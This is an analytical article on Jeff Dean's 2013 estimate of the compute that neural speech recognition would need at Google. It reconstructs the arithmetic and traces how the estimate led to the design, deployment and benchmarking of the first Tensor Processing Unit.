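# Jeff Dean's 2013 speech-recognition compute estimate and the origin of Google's TPU

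## Speech recognition and Google's datacenters before 2013

Around 2013 Jeff Dean, one of Google's earliest engineers, estimated that Google would need about twice as many computers as it had if people talked to their phones for three minutes a day and the company ran its new, more accurate speech recognizer on the ordinary processors in its datacenters. Google responded by designing its own chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and put it into service in 2015.

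Dean's estimate came out as it did because Google's new speech recognizer needed far more arithmetic than a phone user would guess, and because the company's datacenters at the time relied almost entirely on CPUs, the general-purpose processors used in ordinary servers.

### How a recognizer of 2012 worked

A speech recognizer turns continuous sound into a string of words. Google's recognizer began by cutting the audio into overlapping 25-millisecond frames. A new frame started every 10 milliseconds, so one second of speech yielded a hundred frames. For each frame, the program measured the energy in 40 frequency bands.

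Google's recognizer then scored how well each frame matched each of 7,969 small acoustic units. Speech engineers divide a language into thousands of such units because the same "t" sounds different after an "s" than at the start of a word. A single frame gives little evidence of what was said, so a search program combined the scores of successive frames with a model of which words tend to follow which, and picked the sequence of words that fitted best overall.

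For the scoring step, speech recognizers had used a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each acoustic unit with a few bell curves around its typical measurements. Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Google voice search*, call this model the industry's 30-year-old standard. In 2012 Google replaced it with a deep neural network, a program of many layers of weighted sums whose weights come from data, but kept the search step.

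According to *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012), the network took in 11 neighbouring frames at once, a total of 440 numbers, and passed them through four layers of 2,560 units. Each unit multiplied every number it received by a separate weight, added up the products, and squashed the total into the range from 0 to 1 for the next layer. A last layer produced the 7,969 scores.

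From that layout anyone can count the weights: 440 × 2,560 into the first layer, 2,560 × 2,560 for each of the three steps between layers, and 2,560 × 7,969 into the last. The sum is about 41 million. Scoring one frame uses each weight once, for one multiplication and one addition, so with *T* seconds of speech and *W* weights

$$\text{multiply-adds} \approx 100 \times T \times W$$

or roughly 4 billion for each second that somebody talks. Twice the talking costs twice the work, and so does a network twice the size.

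*Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*, a 2011 Google paper by Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao, reports that the search needed scores for only about 25% to 30% of the units at any moment. The older Gaussian mixture systems could skip the bell curves for the rest. But a neural network shares its weights among all the units. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, by Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), notes that the network uses "virtually all its parameters at every frame", which can make it much slower than a mixture model of similar size.

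Vanhoucke and colleagues timed a somewhat smaller network, of about 29 million weights, on a single CPU. Straightforward code took 3.89 seconds to process one second of speech, which is too slow for a live service. They then used instructions that handle several numbers at once and replaced the network's precise numbers with 8-bit integers, which is called quantization. They also processed a few frames together so that the processor fetched the weights less often, and computed the last layer only for units that the search needed. These changes reduced the time to about 0.21 seconds.

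That result was for the neural network alone. In a complete recognizer, including search, on machines set up like Google's production cluster, quantization made processing about three times faster without reducing accuracy. With quantization, 90% of utterances took at most 0.90 times their own duration to process. A neural recognizer could therefore run in real time on CPUs, though with little spare time for the slower utterances.

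### Training and inference

Neural networks require computing time for training, which sets the weights before anyone uses the network, and for inference, which runs the trained network on new input. In speech recognition, inference happens every time somebody speaks.

Training appears to take more computing time than inference. Jaitly and colleagues needed about 321 hours, nearly two weeks, for a single training pass over 5,780 hours of recorded speech on a GPU, a graphics processor that also suits the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, a later article on Google's chip, says that in general training takes days and inference takes milliseconds.

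But that compares a whole training run with a single use. If a million people each speak to their phones for one minute a day, they produce about 16,700 hours of audio daily, almost three times the training set. Training goes over its data several times and does extra work per frame to calculate how the weights should change, so for the first days of such a service it may well account for more of the total computation. After some weeks, using the network has taken more computation than training it, and the gap keeps growing for as long as people use it.

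Desktop dictation software runs on the customer's own computer, but Google ran its recognizer in its own datacenters and did not charge for it. Google therefore paid for the processors and electricity needed for every second of speech, and users had no financial reason to limit their use. Recognition errors did discourage use to some extent, so a more accurate recognizer could raise Google's costs both by requiring more arithmetic per second of speech and by leading people to use it more.

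### DistBelief

Google first responded to the demands of neural networks by using more of the servers it already had. Dean (2019) recounts in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* that a small team built a training system called DistBelief in 2011 and 2012. In a talk at the *Stanford AI Club* (2025), Dean recalled that the datacenters then had lots of CPUs and no special processors for this kind of work. The name DistBelief was partly a joke about colleagues who did not believe the system would work.

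Training a neural network normally runs in strict sequence. The program takes a small batch of examples, computes how each weight should change to reduce the errors, and updates the weights before taking the next batch. This sequence is hard to spread across thousands of machines. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes how Google's DistBelief system could nonetheless train one network on tens of thousands of CPU cores. In the most successful version, many copies of the network ran at once, each on its own share of the data. Before each batch, a copy fetched the current weights from a central store, and afterwards it sent back its corrections. Because the copies did not wait for one another, the central weights had usually changed by the time a correction arrived.

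In the *Stanford AI Club* talk, Dean called this "completely mathematically wrong". He and his colleagues admitted in 2012 that theory offered little assurance that it would work, but reported that it worked remarkably well. Their speech network, which had 42 million weights and almost the same layout as the one above, reached a given accuracy on a great many servers in less than a tenth of the time it took on one GPU. The experiment put no limit on the number of servers, so the result is weak evidence about cost. Splitting a single copy of the speech network over several machines helped much less. Eight machines ran it 2.2 times as fast as one, and adding more slowed it down.

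It is not quite clear how much DistBelief contributed to Google's 2012 breakthrough in speech recognition. Dean credits the system with the "dramatically better accuracy" Google was seeing by the middle of that year. But Jaitly and colleagues, whose results Google published, trained their network on GPUs and used the CPU clusters only to run it. Both accounts can be right if Google retrained its network on DistBelief for the product, and Dean and colleagues do describe their network as one for a commercial speech service.

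### The fall in word errors

In August 2012 Google announced that neural networks were recognizing speech on Android phones. Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, put the reduction in errors at "over 20%". In the research behind the announcement, Jaitly and colleagues measured word error rate, which is the number of word mistakes as a share of the words spoken. On a test set of real voice queries and dictation, it fell from 16.0% to 12.3%, a relative reduction of 23%. The 16.0% came from Google's best Gaussian mixture system, which was trained on much more speech, so the comparison if anything favours the old method. Combining the two systems lowered the rate to 11.8%. On YouTube videos, where the audio is harder to recognize and the vocabulary less predictable, the rate fell from 52.3% to 47.6%, a relative reduction of only 9%.

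The figure usually attached to the TPU story is a 30% reduction in word errors. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, the paper in which Google described the chip, credit deep neural networks with that reduction over "traditional approaches" to speech recognition and call it the largest advance in two decades. The traditional approach was presumably the Gaussian mixture model, but 30% is more than Google published for the 2012 launch. It matches what Dean told a conference in January 2017, when VentureBeat (2017) reported that errors had fallen more than 30% since 2012 and that he attributed the fall to neural networks. The 30% therefore most likely includes several years of improvement, with about the first 23 points coming at once.

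### Why there were no special chips

From 2006 on, according to Jouppi and colleagues, Google's engineers discussed adding other hardware for this kind of arithmetic to the datacenters: GPUs, FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture) and ASICs (chips designed for one kind of task). They decided against all three because only a few applications could use such hardware, and those could run almost free on the datacenters' excess capacity.

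The reasoning is sound as long as there is enough spare capacity. A company that answers the world's search queries has to own enough servers for its busiest hours, so some of them have little to do at quieter times. Running a program on those servers costs little more than the electricity. A special chip has to be bought or designed, and it requires new software and people to maintain both. It may do the job at a tenth of the cost per operation, but that saves little when the job already costs almost nothing. The argument gets weaker as more applications need the same arithmetic.

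Vanhoucke and colleagues write that computing clusters rarely had GPUs in 2011 because of their cost, component reliability and the difficulty of programming them. GPUs were also not obviously faster for live speech. Processing one frame at a time, the GPU took 0.49 seconds per second of speech, while well-tuned integer code on a CPU took 0.47. The GPU was much faster only with large batches, taking 0.02 seconds per second of speech with batches of 128 frames. A single speaker needs 1.28 seconds to produce that many frames, and a phone that waits that long to start processing feels sluggish. Vanhoucke and colleagues offered their CPU techniques as "an effective alternative to the use of specialized hardware", and their measurements support that claim for one recognizer serving one speaker.

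They could not measure the combined load from all of Google's users, because that level of use did not exist yet.

### Back-of-the-envelope estimates

Engineers answer such questions with a back-of-the-envelope estimate, also called a Fermi estimate after the physicist Enrico Fermi. They multiply a few guessed quantities, aiming to get the right order of magnitude (power of ten).

Suppose a librarian wants to know whether the text of a million books would fit on an eight-terabyte disk drive. A book might have 300 pages with 2,000 characters on each, and a character takes one byte to store, so a book takes 600,000 bytes. A million books take 600 billion bytes, or 0.6 terabytes, which fits easily on the drive.

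The librarian has not checked any books, so both guesses could be poor. If real books have twice as many pages and twice as many characters per page, the total is 2.4 terabytes, four times the estimate. The books would still fit because the first estimate was so far below the limit. Ten million books would take up 6 terabytes by this estimate, which also fits, but the drive would overflow if either guess were too low by a factor of two, so someone would have to count some pages.

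## The 2013 estimate and its arithmetic

No public copy of Dean's original calculation has turned up. The estimate is known only from a handful of retellings by people who worked at Google at the time, the earliest from 2017. Most start from people talking to their phones for three minutes a day, and all end with Google needing at least twice as many computers as it had. They differ most on how many people would be talking, and the number of computers needed is directly proportional to that figure.

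### The accounts

The earliest account is in the TPU paper that Jouppi and colleagues published in April 2017. Norm Jouppi, the chip's technical lead, repeated the story the same day in a Google blog post, *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* (2017). His team gave two talks that summer, both titled *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) put the estimate on a slide for the first talk, on 26 June. Jouppi and colleagues changed the figure in the estimate for the second, at the Hot Chips conference on 22 August.

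Dean gave versions of the story in his 2019 paper, in an interview with Gartenberg (2024) for *TPU transformation*, and in his November 2025 *Stanford AI Club* talk. Jonathan Ross, who worked on the chip and later founded the chip company Groq, told it on stage in *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, probably in spring 2024, since he was speaking a few weeks after Nvidia announced its B200 chip.

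| Account | Year given for the estimate | People talking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jouppi and colleagues, paper, April 2017 | 2013 | "people" | datacenters double |
| Jouppi, blog, April 2017 | about 2011 | "people" | datacenters double |
| Jouppi and colleagues, slides, June 2017 | 2013 | not given | 2 times the fleet |
| Jouppi and colleagues, slides, August 2017 | 2013 | "users" | 2 to 3 times the fleet |
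| Dean, paper, 2019 | not given | not given | computers double |
| Ross, interview, probably 2024 | 2012 | not given | datacenters double or triple |
| Gartenberg, quoting Dean, 2024 | "just over a decade ago" | hundreds of millions | computers double |
| *Stanford AI Club*, Dean's talk, 2025 | not given | 100 million | computers double |

All eight accounts come from Google staff or one former employee, and most of these people worked together. Five accounts give the same figure of three minutes, and all eight give at least a doubling. This is good evidence that the figures circulated inside Google, but the accounts are not eight independent confirmations that the calculation was correct.

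### Who did the sum, and when

None of the 2017 accounts names the person who made the estimate. Jouppi and colleagues wrote only of "a projection" in a paper with more than 70 authors, including Dean. In 2019 Dean wrote of "one back of the envelope calculation" without saying whose it was. He told Gartenberg in 2024 that "we" did the maths, then said "I did" at Stanford a year later.

Ross's version partly supports Dean. In it, Dean shows Google's leadership two slides, the first with the good news that machine learning works and the second with the bad news that Google can't afford it. Dean argued the case in this version, though he could have used somebody else's numbers. *The Great A.I. Awakening*, published in The New York Times in December 2016, before any of these accounts, described TPUs as the chips "that Dean had called for". So his part in the story was not added later, and the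 simplest reading is that he did the calculation himself and used "we" out of habit or politeness.

The year is less certain. Jouppi wrote in April 2017 that the need for TPUs emerged "about six years ago", or around 2011, but he was dating Google's growing use of neural networks, not necessarily the calculation. Ross starts the story in 2012.

In his Stanford talk, Dean said that his colleagues had just produced a very good speech model that Google "hadn't rolled out". Yet neural networks were already recognizing speech on Android phones by August 2012. Either Dean made his estimate before that launch and it didn't change anyone's mind about chips until 2013, or he was estimating the compute needed for a later network, probably a larger one. The TPU paper's statement that the "conversation changed in 2013" fits both explanations. If it was a later network, the published details of the 2012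 model understate what Dean was trying to run.

### How many people, and how much is double

Jouppi and colleagues gave the number of minutes but not the number of people, so nobody could reproduce the calculation from the paper. Some retellings applied the estimate to all of Google's users. Computerworld wrote in 2017 of "all its users" talking for three minutes a day. In a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, host Alessio Fanelli also described it to Dean as covering everybody who used Google. Dean answered the rest of the question and neither confirmed nor corrected the number.

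Dean's own figures are "hundreds of millions" in 2024 and 100 million at Stanford in 2025, where he told the audience that the numbers were "random numbers pulled out of my head". He could have meant that he guessed them when he first did the estimate, or that he was making them up as he spoke. He can't have made up the three minutes at Stanford, since that figure was in print eight years earlier, but he may have made up the 100 million there.

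Dean wrote in 2019 that the calculation rested on "bold-but-still-plausible assumptions" about how much more people would use speech recognition once it made fewer mistakes. None of the accounts gives the actual use at the time, so it is hard to tell how bold the assumptions were.

Google's engineers had a name for such jumps, "success-disaster", and the term appears with the estimate in both sets of 2017 slides. Ross uses it for cases where a new model works well enough to go into a product, but the computing needed to run it suddenly rises 10 or 20 times and the company can't get enough machines.

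"Double" is also ambiguous. Dean was clear in 2024 that the new load would take "basically all the compute power that Google had deployed", so the company would need one more fleet on top of the one it had. The June 2017 slides are less clear. Their phrase "2X whole datacenter fleet for DNNs" (deep neural networks) could mean two fleets in total, or two for neural networks alone, which would have brought Google's total to three. Perhaps the "2X-3X" in the August slides comes from this ambiguity, or perhaps the engineers had made the calculation with more than one set of assumptions. Ross's "double or triple" matches the August slides.

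Some accounts also leave out speech. The June slides refer to neural networks in general, as does a Google Cloud post that attributes a possible doubling to their demands. Dean's versions are narrower. At Stanford, he said Google would have had to double its computers "just to roll out" better speech recognition.

Only Ross estimates the cost. He multiplies 20 to 40 datacenters by an average of a billion dollars each and gets $20 billion to $40 billion. If 20 more datacenters would have doubled the total, Google already had about 20. The Register's *Revealed* made a somewhat lower outside estimate in 2017. It counted 15 major sites and assumed a billion dollars for each, so a doubling would cost about $15 billion. Both estimates use the same cost per datacenter, but The Register's figure is an assumption and Ross's is a round average, so neither does much to confirm the other.

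Ross's memory is also unreliable on some details. He says Google's 2012 speech model transcribed speech better than humans, but the network Google described that year got about one word in eight wrong. His dollar figures are best taken as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### A reconstruction

With a number of users and a number of minutes, it is possible to rebuild the calculation, but the result is a reconstruction and Dean may have used other inputs, or a shorter route. The general form is

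$$\text{servers} = \frac{U \times s \times R \times P}{86{,}400 \times C}$$

where *U* is the number of users, *s* the seconds each of them talks per day, and *R* the number of arithmetic operations needed for one second of audio. *P* is the peak factor, meaning how much busier the busiest time is than the average. *C* is the number of operations per second that a server can keep up in practice, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

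Dean's estimate assumed 100 million users each talking for three minutes a day, which adds up to 18 billion seconds of speech. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives an average of about 208,000 simultaneous streams. But people sleep, and many share a time zone, so Google needs enough servers for the busy hours. If peak demand is 2.5 times the average, which is a guess, the number rises to about 521,000 streams.

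If Dean had the 2012 recognizer in mind, the work per stream can be calculated from its 41 million weights, rounded here to 40 million. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per frame, so at 100 frames per second, each second of audio takes 8 billion operations.

This calculation uses a server speed of 10<sup>11</sup> (100 billion) operations per second. A published measurement suggests that this is about right. In 2011, Google's speech engineers reported that their well-tuned code, running a network of 29 million weights, needed 0.21 seconds on one CPU for each second of speech. That is about 28 billion operations per second, so the assumed server equals three or four such processors running at that rate.

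The other measurement is from later hardware, an 18-core Intel CPU of the kind in Google's servers in 2015. According to the slides that Jouppi and colleagues showed at Hot Chips, the CPU ran a network of 20 million weights 5,482 times a second, which is about 2.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second. A server with two of these chips would run at over four times the assumed speed, and a 2013 server would presumably be slower than that.

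Those timings also show why such an estimate should not use a processor's advertised speed. The chip reached about a sixth of its nominal peak of 1.3 trillion floating-point operations per second. It could run the network 2.4 times as fast with larger batches of inputs, but then the slowest responses took about 21 milliseconds instead of 7, too long for many of Google's products.

Putting the numbers together:

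$$\frac{521{,}000 \times 8 \times 10^{9}}{10^{11}} \approx 42{,}000 \text{ servers}$$

A cruder check, which doesn't count operations, gives a similar result. If each person talking occupies one processor core and each server has 16 cores, 521,000 streams need about 33,000 servers.

The last number, the size of Google's fleet, is the least certain because Google did not publish it. If the company had a million servers, a round number chosen for convenience, 42,000 servers would be about 4% of them. A million servers spread evenly over the 15 sites that The Register counted would be about 67,000 per site. The reconstructed demand would therefore fit in one datacenter with room to spare, while Ross remembers 20 to 40 datacenters.

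### Closing the gap

The reconstruction falls short of a doubling by a factor of 24. Assuming a smaller fleet of 200,000 servers would still leave it short by nearly a factor of five. The formula only multiplies and divides, so it is easy to see how much changing each of the other inputs could narrow the gap.

| Change to one input | Factor | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 42,000 |
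| 300 million users instead of 100 million | 3 | 125,000 |
| 1 billion users | 10 | 417,000 |
| 100 million weights instead of 40 million | 2.5 | 104,000 |
| Peak factor of 5 instead of 2.5 | 2 | 83,000 |
| Word search as costly as the network | 2 | 83,000 |
| Precise numbers instead of 8-bit integers | 3 | 125,000 |
| Straightforward code instead of tuned code | 18.5 | 770,000 |

More users would be the obvious explanation for the gap. Dean said "hundreds of millions" in 2024, and 300 million users would shrink the gap from a factor of 24 to a factor of 8. A billion users, which is closer to the "everybody" of the podcast and the press, would shrink it to 2.4. But if Dean did start from 100 million, the extra computation must come from something other than the number of users.

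With 100 million users and a peak of 521,000 streams, a million additional servers would be almost two for every person talking at the peak. Google's 2011 recognizer could already keep up with one speaker on one CPU. For its size alone to require two servers per speaker, a network would need close to a billion weights. In July 2016, three years after the estimate, the six networks that made up 95% of the TPU's work had between 5 million and 100 million weights each, according to Jouppi and colleagues. It is hard to believe that a speech network in 2013 would have been ten times as large as the largest of these.

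It is more plausible that several networks ran at once. Speech researchers often combine several models' scores to reduce errors, and each added model has to process every frame. Five networks of 100 million weights each would multiply the work by 12.5. No evidence shows that Google planned such a system for this product, but Dean's description of a model too good to have been rolled out yet would fit a research system like this better than the lean network already on Android phones.

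Poor efficiency could explain most of the gap by itself. Tuning had made the 2011 code 18.5 times faster. Using the speed of an untuned research model, with no other change, would have given Dean about 770,000 servers. But he knew the tuning work and cites it in his 2019 paper, so it would be odd for him to ignore all of it. He could plausibly have assumed a new model that nobody had yet converted to 8-bit integers, which would run about three times slower in a complete recognizer.

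The baseline omits the word search, which runs on the same CPUs. The computation it needs depends on how many possible sentences the program considers, so assuming it needs as much as the network is a guess. Google's servers also ran other workloads, and operators don't plan to run servers at full load all day, so a further allowance for idle capacity would be normal.

None of these changes has to be extreme if they are combined. With 300 million users, a network of 100 million weights, a search that takes as much compute as the network, and servers at half the assumed efficiency, the factors multiply to 30 and the answer is 1.25 million servers, slightly more than enough to double a fleet of a million. This is weak support for Dean's result, because with this many adjustable inputs almost any answer is possible. But the exercise rules out, or nearly rules out, the simplest version of the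 story, in which 100 million people talking for three minutes a day to the 2012 recognizer, with well-tuned code, use up a fleet of a million servers.

Even a smaller estimate of 42,000 servers would have meant spending about $600 million on one feature of a free product. That assumes about $15,000 for each server and its share of the building, based on The Register's prices and a million servers across Google's 15 sites. Speech was also only the first product in line, and Dean called it "just the tip of the iceberg" of what Google might do with neural networks. He pointed out that even if the company could afford to double its datacenters, it would still need time to pour concrete, sign contracts with wind farms, and order and install the machines.

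## From the estimate to a working chip, 2013 to 2017

After the estimate, Google looked for chips that could do a neural network's arithmetic for less money, as an alternative to doubling its datacenters. It could buy GPUs from Nvidia or reconfigurable FPGAs from other companies, but it would have to design an ASIC itself, which would take longest. Google eventually installed all three, each for a different job.

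### GPUs and FPGAs

Google used the GPUs for training. In 2014 it bought 40,000 of them from Nvidia for about $130 million, or $3,250 each, according to The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit*, which draws on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. No user is waiting for a training run, so a GPU can process large batches at close to full speed. GPUs were less suited to inference. Google's speech engineers had found in 2011 that a GPU given one frame at a time was no faster than well-tuned CPU code. The Chip Letter adds that depending on a single supplier would have been risky. That is plausible, but Google's paper on the chip doesn't give it as a reason for building one.

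The TPU project started with FPGAs. Jouppi and colleagues write that they abandoned them because the FPGAs of the time could not compete with GPUs on performance. In The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google’s TPU Architecture*, Jouppi explained that FPGAs are easy to change but are slower and use more electricity than ASICs. An FPGA version still reached the datacenters six months before the ASIC. The team called it a "pipe cleaner" because Google's staff used it to work through the procedures for deploying a new kind of accelerator.

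Microsoft instead put FPGAs into its datacenters in 2015, under the name Catapult. These ran image networks 2.3 times as fast as an ordinary server. The TPU was 40 to 70 times as fast on its own image networks, though Jouppi and colleagues admit that the two results are not directly comparable.

Google set a target for the ASIC of ten times better cost-performance than GPUs on inference. A chip only 30% better would hardly have justified the effort, because GPUs were already available and would improve while Google designed the ASIC.

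### Fifteen months

Google's engineers agree that the chip took 15 months from the start of the project to deployment, but they give different start dates. The August 2017 slides by Jouppi and colleagues give 2014, while Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, gives late 2013. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the chip on 18 May 2016 and said it had been running in the datacenters for more than a year. That puts deployment no later than May 2015 and the start of the project no later than February 2014, so the two start dates are probably a few months apart.

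Google had never designed a processor before. Jouppi told The Next Platform that the company was hiring the team while building the chip, and that it shipped the first silicon without corrections.

The schedule explains much of the design. The engineers chose an older, well-understood 28-nanometre manufacturing process and a slow clock of 700 MHz. They put the chip on a card that fits a disk slot in an existing server, and had the server send instructions so that the chip would not need circuits to fetch them. They also left out hardware for skipping zeros and most energy-saving features. Without those energy-saving features, a TPU at 10% load draws 88% of its full-load power, compared with 56% for the CPU.

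The shortcut that slowed the chip most was probably the use of ordinary, rather slow memory. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that the TPU would have been about three times as fast with the memory used on Nvidia's K80, a GPU of the same period.

### Ross's side project

Jonathan Ross remembers the beginning differently. He says in *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* that he tested advertising systems by day and, from 2012, worked with the speech team at night. The team bought him hardware, and a vice president paid for the work from what he called his slush fund. Social Capital, the investment firm that first backed Groq, says Ross had overheard the speech team complaining that it couldn't get enough compute. Ross says in Modern CTO Podcast's *Jonathan Ross* that the work began as an FPGA accelerator and was a "20% project", Google's term for a project done in the time employees may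 spend on their own ideas.

By his account, two other groups at Google were also building accelerators, with more conventional designs. Nobody expected his to succeed, which left him free to try unusual ideas. He arrived at a grid of multipliers with data flowing through it, then learned from someone else that this was a decades-old idea called a systolic array.

Google's own papers describe a top-down start, with a projection in 2013 followed by a high-priority project. The two accounts can be reconciled. Jouppi and colleagues also say that the work began with FPGAs, and they refer readers to patent applications with Ross as first author for details of the design. Gartenberg writes that a team "already exploring custom silicon designs" brought in people from other machine-learning groups. Most likely a small effort already existed when Dean made his case to the leadership, and his estimate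 got it money, senior engineers and a deadline. Ross similarly recalls that success brought in "the adult supervision".

It is harder to say how much of the final chip was Ross's work. The claim that he designed and implemented its core elements comes from his own biography. The paper names Jouppi as senior architect and thanks Luiz Barroso and James Laudon for helping to start the project. If Ross has his dates right, the well-known 15-month figure leaves out a year or more of earlier work.

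### Why the TPU was cheaper per operation

The chip multiplies 8-bit integers. Each multiplication takes about a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area needed for 16-bit floating-point numbers, which store a fraction and an exponent. Addition takes 13 times less energy and 38 times less area. Storing weights in 8 bits also takes a quarter of the memory of the 32-bit numbers that the K80 used.

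Dean told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that the team had not been sure 8-bit serving would work. Short integers had already worked for speech, but the chip was also meant for vision, translation and search ranking. As a fallback, the chip could also take 16-bit numbers, at half speed if either the weights or the inputs were 16-bit and at a quarter speed if both were. In the end 8 bits were enough, and *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* reports that developers trained the applications to match floating-point accuracy.

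A CPU uses most of its energy to fetch numbers from memory and handle instructions, and little for the arithmetic itself. The TPU saves energy with a grid of multipliers that uses each fetched number many times.

In a two-by-two example grid, the top row holds the weights 2 and 1, the bottom row holds 4 and 6, and the inputs are 3 and 5. At the first tick of the clock, the input 3 enters the top-left cell, which computes 3 × 2 = 6. At the second tick, that 6 moves down and the input 5 enters the bottom-left cell, which adds 5 × 4 to get 26. At the same tick, the input 3 moves right into the top-right cell, which computes 3 × 1 = 3. At the third tick, that product moves down and the input 5 moves right into the bottom-right cell, which adds 5 × 6 to get 33. The grid has now computed both weighted sums, and the chip has read each input only once.

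The TPU does this with 256 rows and 256 columns, so every input meets 256 weights on its way across. Once the grid is full, all 65,536 cells work at every tick. Each does one multiplication and one addition, which gives a peak of

$$65{,}536 \times 2 \times 700 \text{ million} \approx 92 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

The chip's grid can do 46 trillion multiply-adds a second, but only if weights arrive fast enough. A network of 20 million weights does not fit inside the grid, so the chip has to load them from memory, which delivers about 34 billion 8-bit weights a second. To keep the grid busy, the chip has to use each weight it loads about 1,350 times, and processing inputs in batches allows it to reuse weights.

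The chip reuses each set of weights by running many inputs through it before loading the next. One speaker takes two seconds to produce 200 frames of speech, but a thousand people talking at once produce that many in two milliseconds. Large batches are therefore much more practical for a service with many users, if the chip processes each batch quickly.

Control logic, the circuitry that directs the work, takes up just 2% of the TPU. The chip has no caches or branch prediction, which CPUs use to guess what a program will need next. Those features speed up the average case but make timing uneven, and Google's developers cared about the slowest 1% of responses. The TPU has about a dozen instructions, and a single one can keep the grid busy for thousands of clock cycles. The chip is less than half the size of the Intel CPU Google compared it with, and typically draws 40 watts when busy, compared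 with the CPU's 145.

### The 2017 measurements

Jouppi and colleagues tested six neural-network applications that made up 95% of the work on Google's TPUs. They compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and with one of the two chips on a K80 card. Two of the networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered kind Google used for speech in 2012. Two were LSTMs, which carry information from one step of a sequence to the next, and two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same few weights across an image.

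| Network | Uses of each weight per load | Trillion operations per second (peak 92) | Speed relative to CPU | Speed relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 12.3 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 9.7 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 86.0 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 14.1 | 71.0 | 26.3 |

The memory limit explains most of the second column of numbers. MLP0 uses each weight 200 times but would need to use it 1,350 times to reach the chip's peak speed, so it should reach about 15% of the peak, or 13.6 trillion operations per second, and it actually reached 12.3 trillion. Even so, the TPU ran MLP0 225,000 times a second within the 7-millisecond limit that the application's developer set, 41 times the CPU's rate.

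Google's main claim was that the TPU ran 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips. That range comes from averages weighted by how much Google used each network, which were 15.3 times the GPU's speed and 29.2 times the CPU's. A geometric mean, which counts all six networks equally, gives 13.2 times the GPU's speed and 14.5 times the CPU's. Google also claimed 30 to 80 times the operations per watt, but that range excludes the host server's power use. With the server included, the TPU did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the GPU and 17 to 34 times as much as the CPU.

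Google would not publish prices and used watts as a stand-in for cost, so outsiders can't check the tenfold target directly. Jouppi says the chip beat the target, counting purchase and lifetime power together, and the power measurements make that believable.

The CPU was at a disadvantage because it ran the networks in floating point. Rewriting them for 8-bit integers took a lot of work, and Google had done it for only one network, which then ran about 3.5 times as fast. The team estimated that if all six gained as much, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt over the CPU, excluding the host server, would fall from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. The lower range is fairer for speech, since Google already had 8-bit CPU code for it. LSTM1 would have run about three times as fast on the CPU as on the TPU.

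Critics mostly attacked the choice of GPU. The K80 was an old design by April 2017, and readers commenting on The Next Platform accused Google of choosing a weak GPU for the comparison when Nvidia had newer chips that handled 8-bit integers. Google answered that the K80 was the right GPU from the TPU's period. Nvidia announced it six months before the TPU went into service, and the two chips came from the same generation of manufacturing. The newer Maxwell and P40 GPUs did not check their internal memory for errors, which ruled them out for Google's datacenters. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* adds that cloud companies took 5 to 25 months after a new GPU was announced to offer it to customers.

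This is a good defence of the decision Google made in 2013, when none of the newer chips was for sale, but it is less useful for judging how far ahead the TPU still was in 2017. The TPU's lead had shrunk a good deal in two years, though it was still ahead in rated peak performance per watt. The P40 was rated at 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts, and the TPU at 92 trillion at 75 watts, or about 6.5 times as many per watt.

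### Ten times as many chips

"We thought we'd maybe build under 10,000 of them," Andy Swing, an engineer on Google's machine-learning hardware, told Gartenberg. Google built over 100,000.

At the MLP0 rate, a TPU does about 9 trillion operations per second, as much as 90 of the servers assumed in the reconstruction of Dean's estimate. Fewer than 500 TPUs could therefore replace the 42,000 servers of the basic reconstruction, and about 11,000 could replace a whole fleet of a million servers, which is close to the 10,000 Google planned. The million was only a round number, so the match could be luck, but a plan for about 10,000 chips is roughly what one would expect if Google was preparing for the demand Dean estimated and not much more. At the LSTM1 rate, the slowest in the table, replacing the million servers would take 36,000 chips.

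In July 2016, MLPs took up 61% of the deployed TPUs, LSTMs 29% and CNNs 5%. Jouppi and colleagues identify four of the six applications: RankBrain, which helps rank search results; part of Google Translate; the image classifier Inception; and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. None of the four is a speech application. In *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, Jouppi (2016) mentions voice search as a user of machine learning, but the applications he lists as running on TPUs are RankBrain, Street View and AlphaGo. His April 2017 post doesn't mention speech among the TPU's uses either. Swing does include "speech projects" in his list of TPU uses, but doesn't say how large they were.

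One of the two unnamed applications could be a speech recognizer. LSTM1 is the better candidate, though this is a guess, because its developers were already specifying response times in 2014, two years before Google Translate rolled out its neural system, and because Google had moved voice search to recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, by 2015. If LSTM1 was the recognizer, speech accounted for less than 29% of the deployed chips, and the application that had justified the TPU gained the least from it, running 1.2 times as fast as on a CPU.

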